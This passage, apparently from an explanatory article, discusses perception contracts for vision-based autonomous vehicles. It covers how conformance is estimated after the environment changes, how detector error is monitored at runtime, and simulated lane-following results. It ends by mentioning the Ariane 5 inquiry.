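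A change in the environment is harder to handle because it affects conformance. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that perception still behaves as the safety proof assumes. In a simple simulated navigation task, this probability was between 65% and 78% in four tests where the environment had not changed. It was zero in ten changed environments, where the success rate had fallen from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

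These were large changes. Peper and colleagues left out smaller ones because they couldn't say for certain whether the original guarantee still held, but engineers most need such a test in those cases. Their overall figure is the median over all the system's states, so perception may have changed in nearly half of them without affecting it. They chose the median because some states had too little data for a reliable estimate, but rare states may be the dangerous ones.

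Engineers can also monitor a contract while the system is running. A car can't check its detector's error directly, because the true distance to an obstacle isn't available to it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes estimating the likely error from the detector's output, so that the controller can allow for it. In a similar approach by Miao and colleagues, software estimates which true states could have produced the output, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of them were real.

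They tested this on a simulated car that followed another vehicle along a lane, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With real perception software, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened those trips by an average of only 2.8%. In the remaining 12, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set, so the contract's conformance condition failed.

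The correction is therefore useful, but it relies on another learned model that can also be wrong. On data not used in training, this model's estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Some of a contract's other assumptions are easier to check. A car can measure its own speed and how well its brakes work, and slow down when the margin for perception errors becomes too small. Ariane 5's engineers knew its planned flight path, and the inquiry concluded that a ground test using that path would have exposed the fault.
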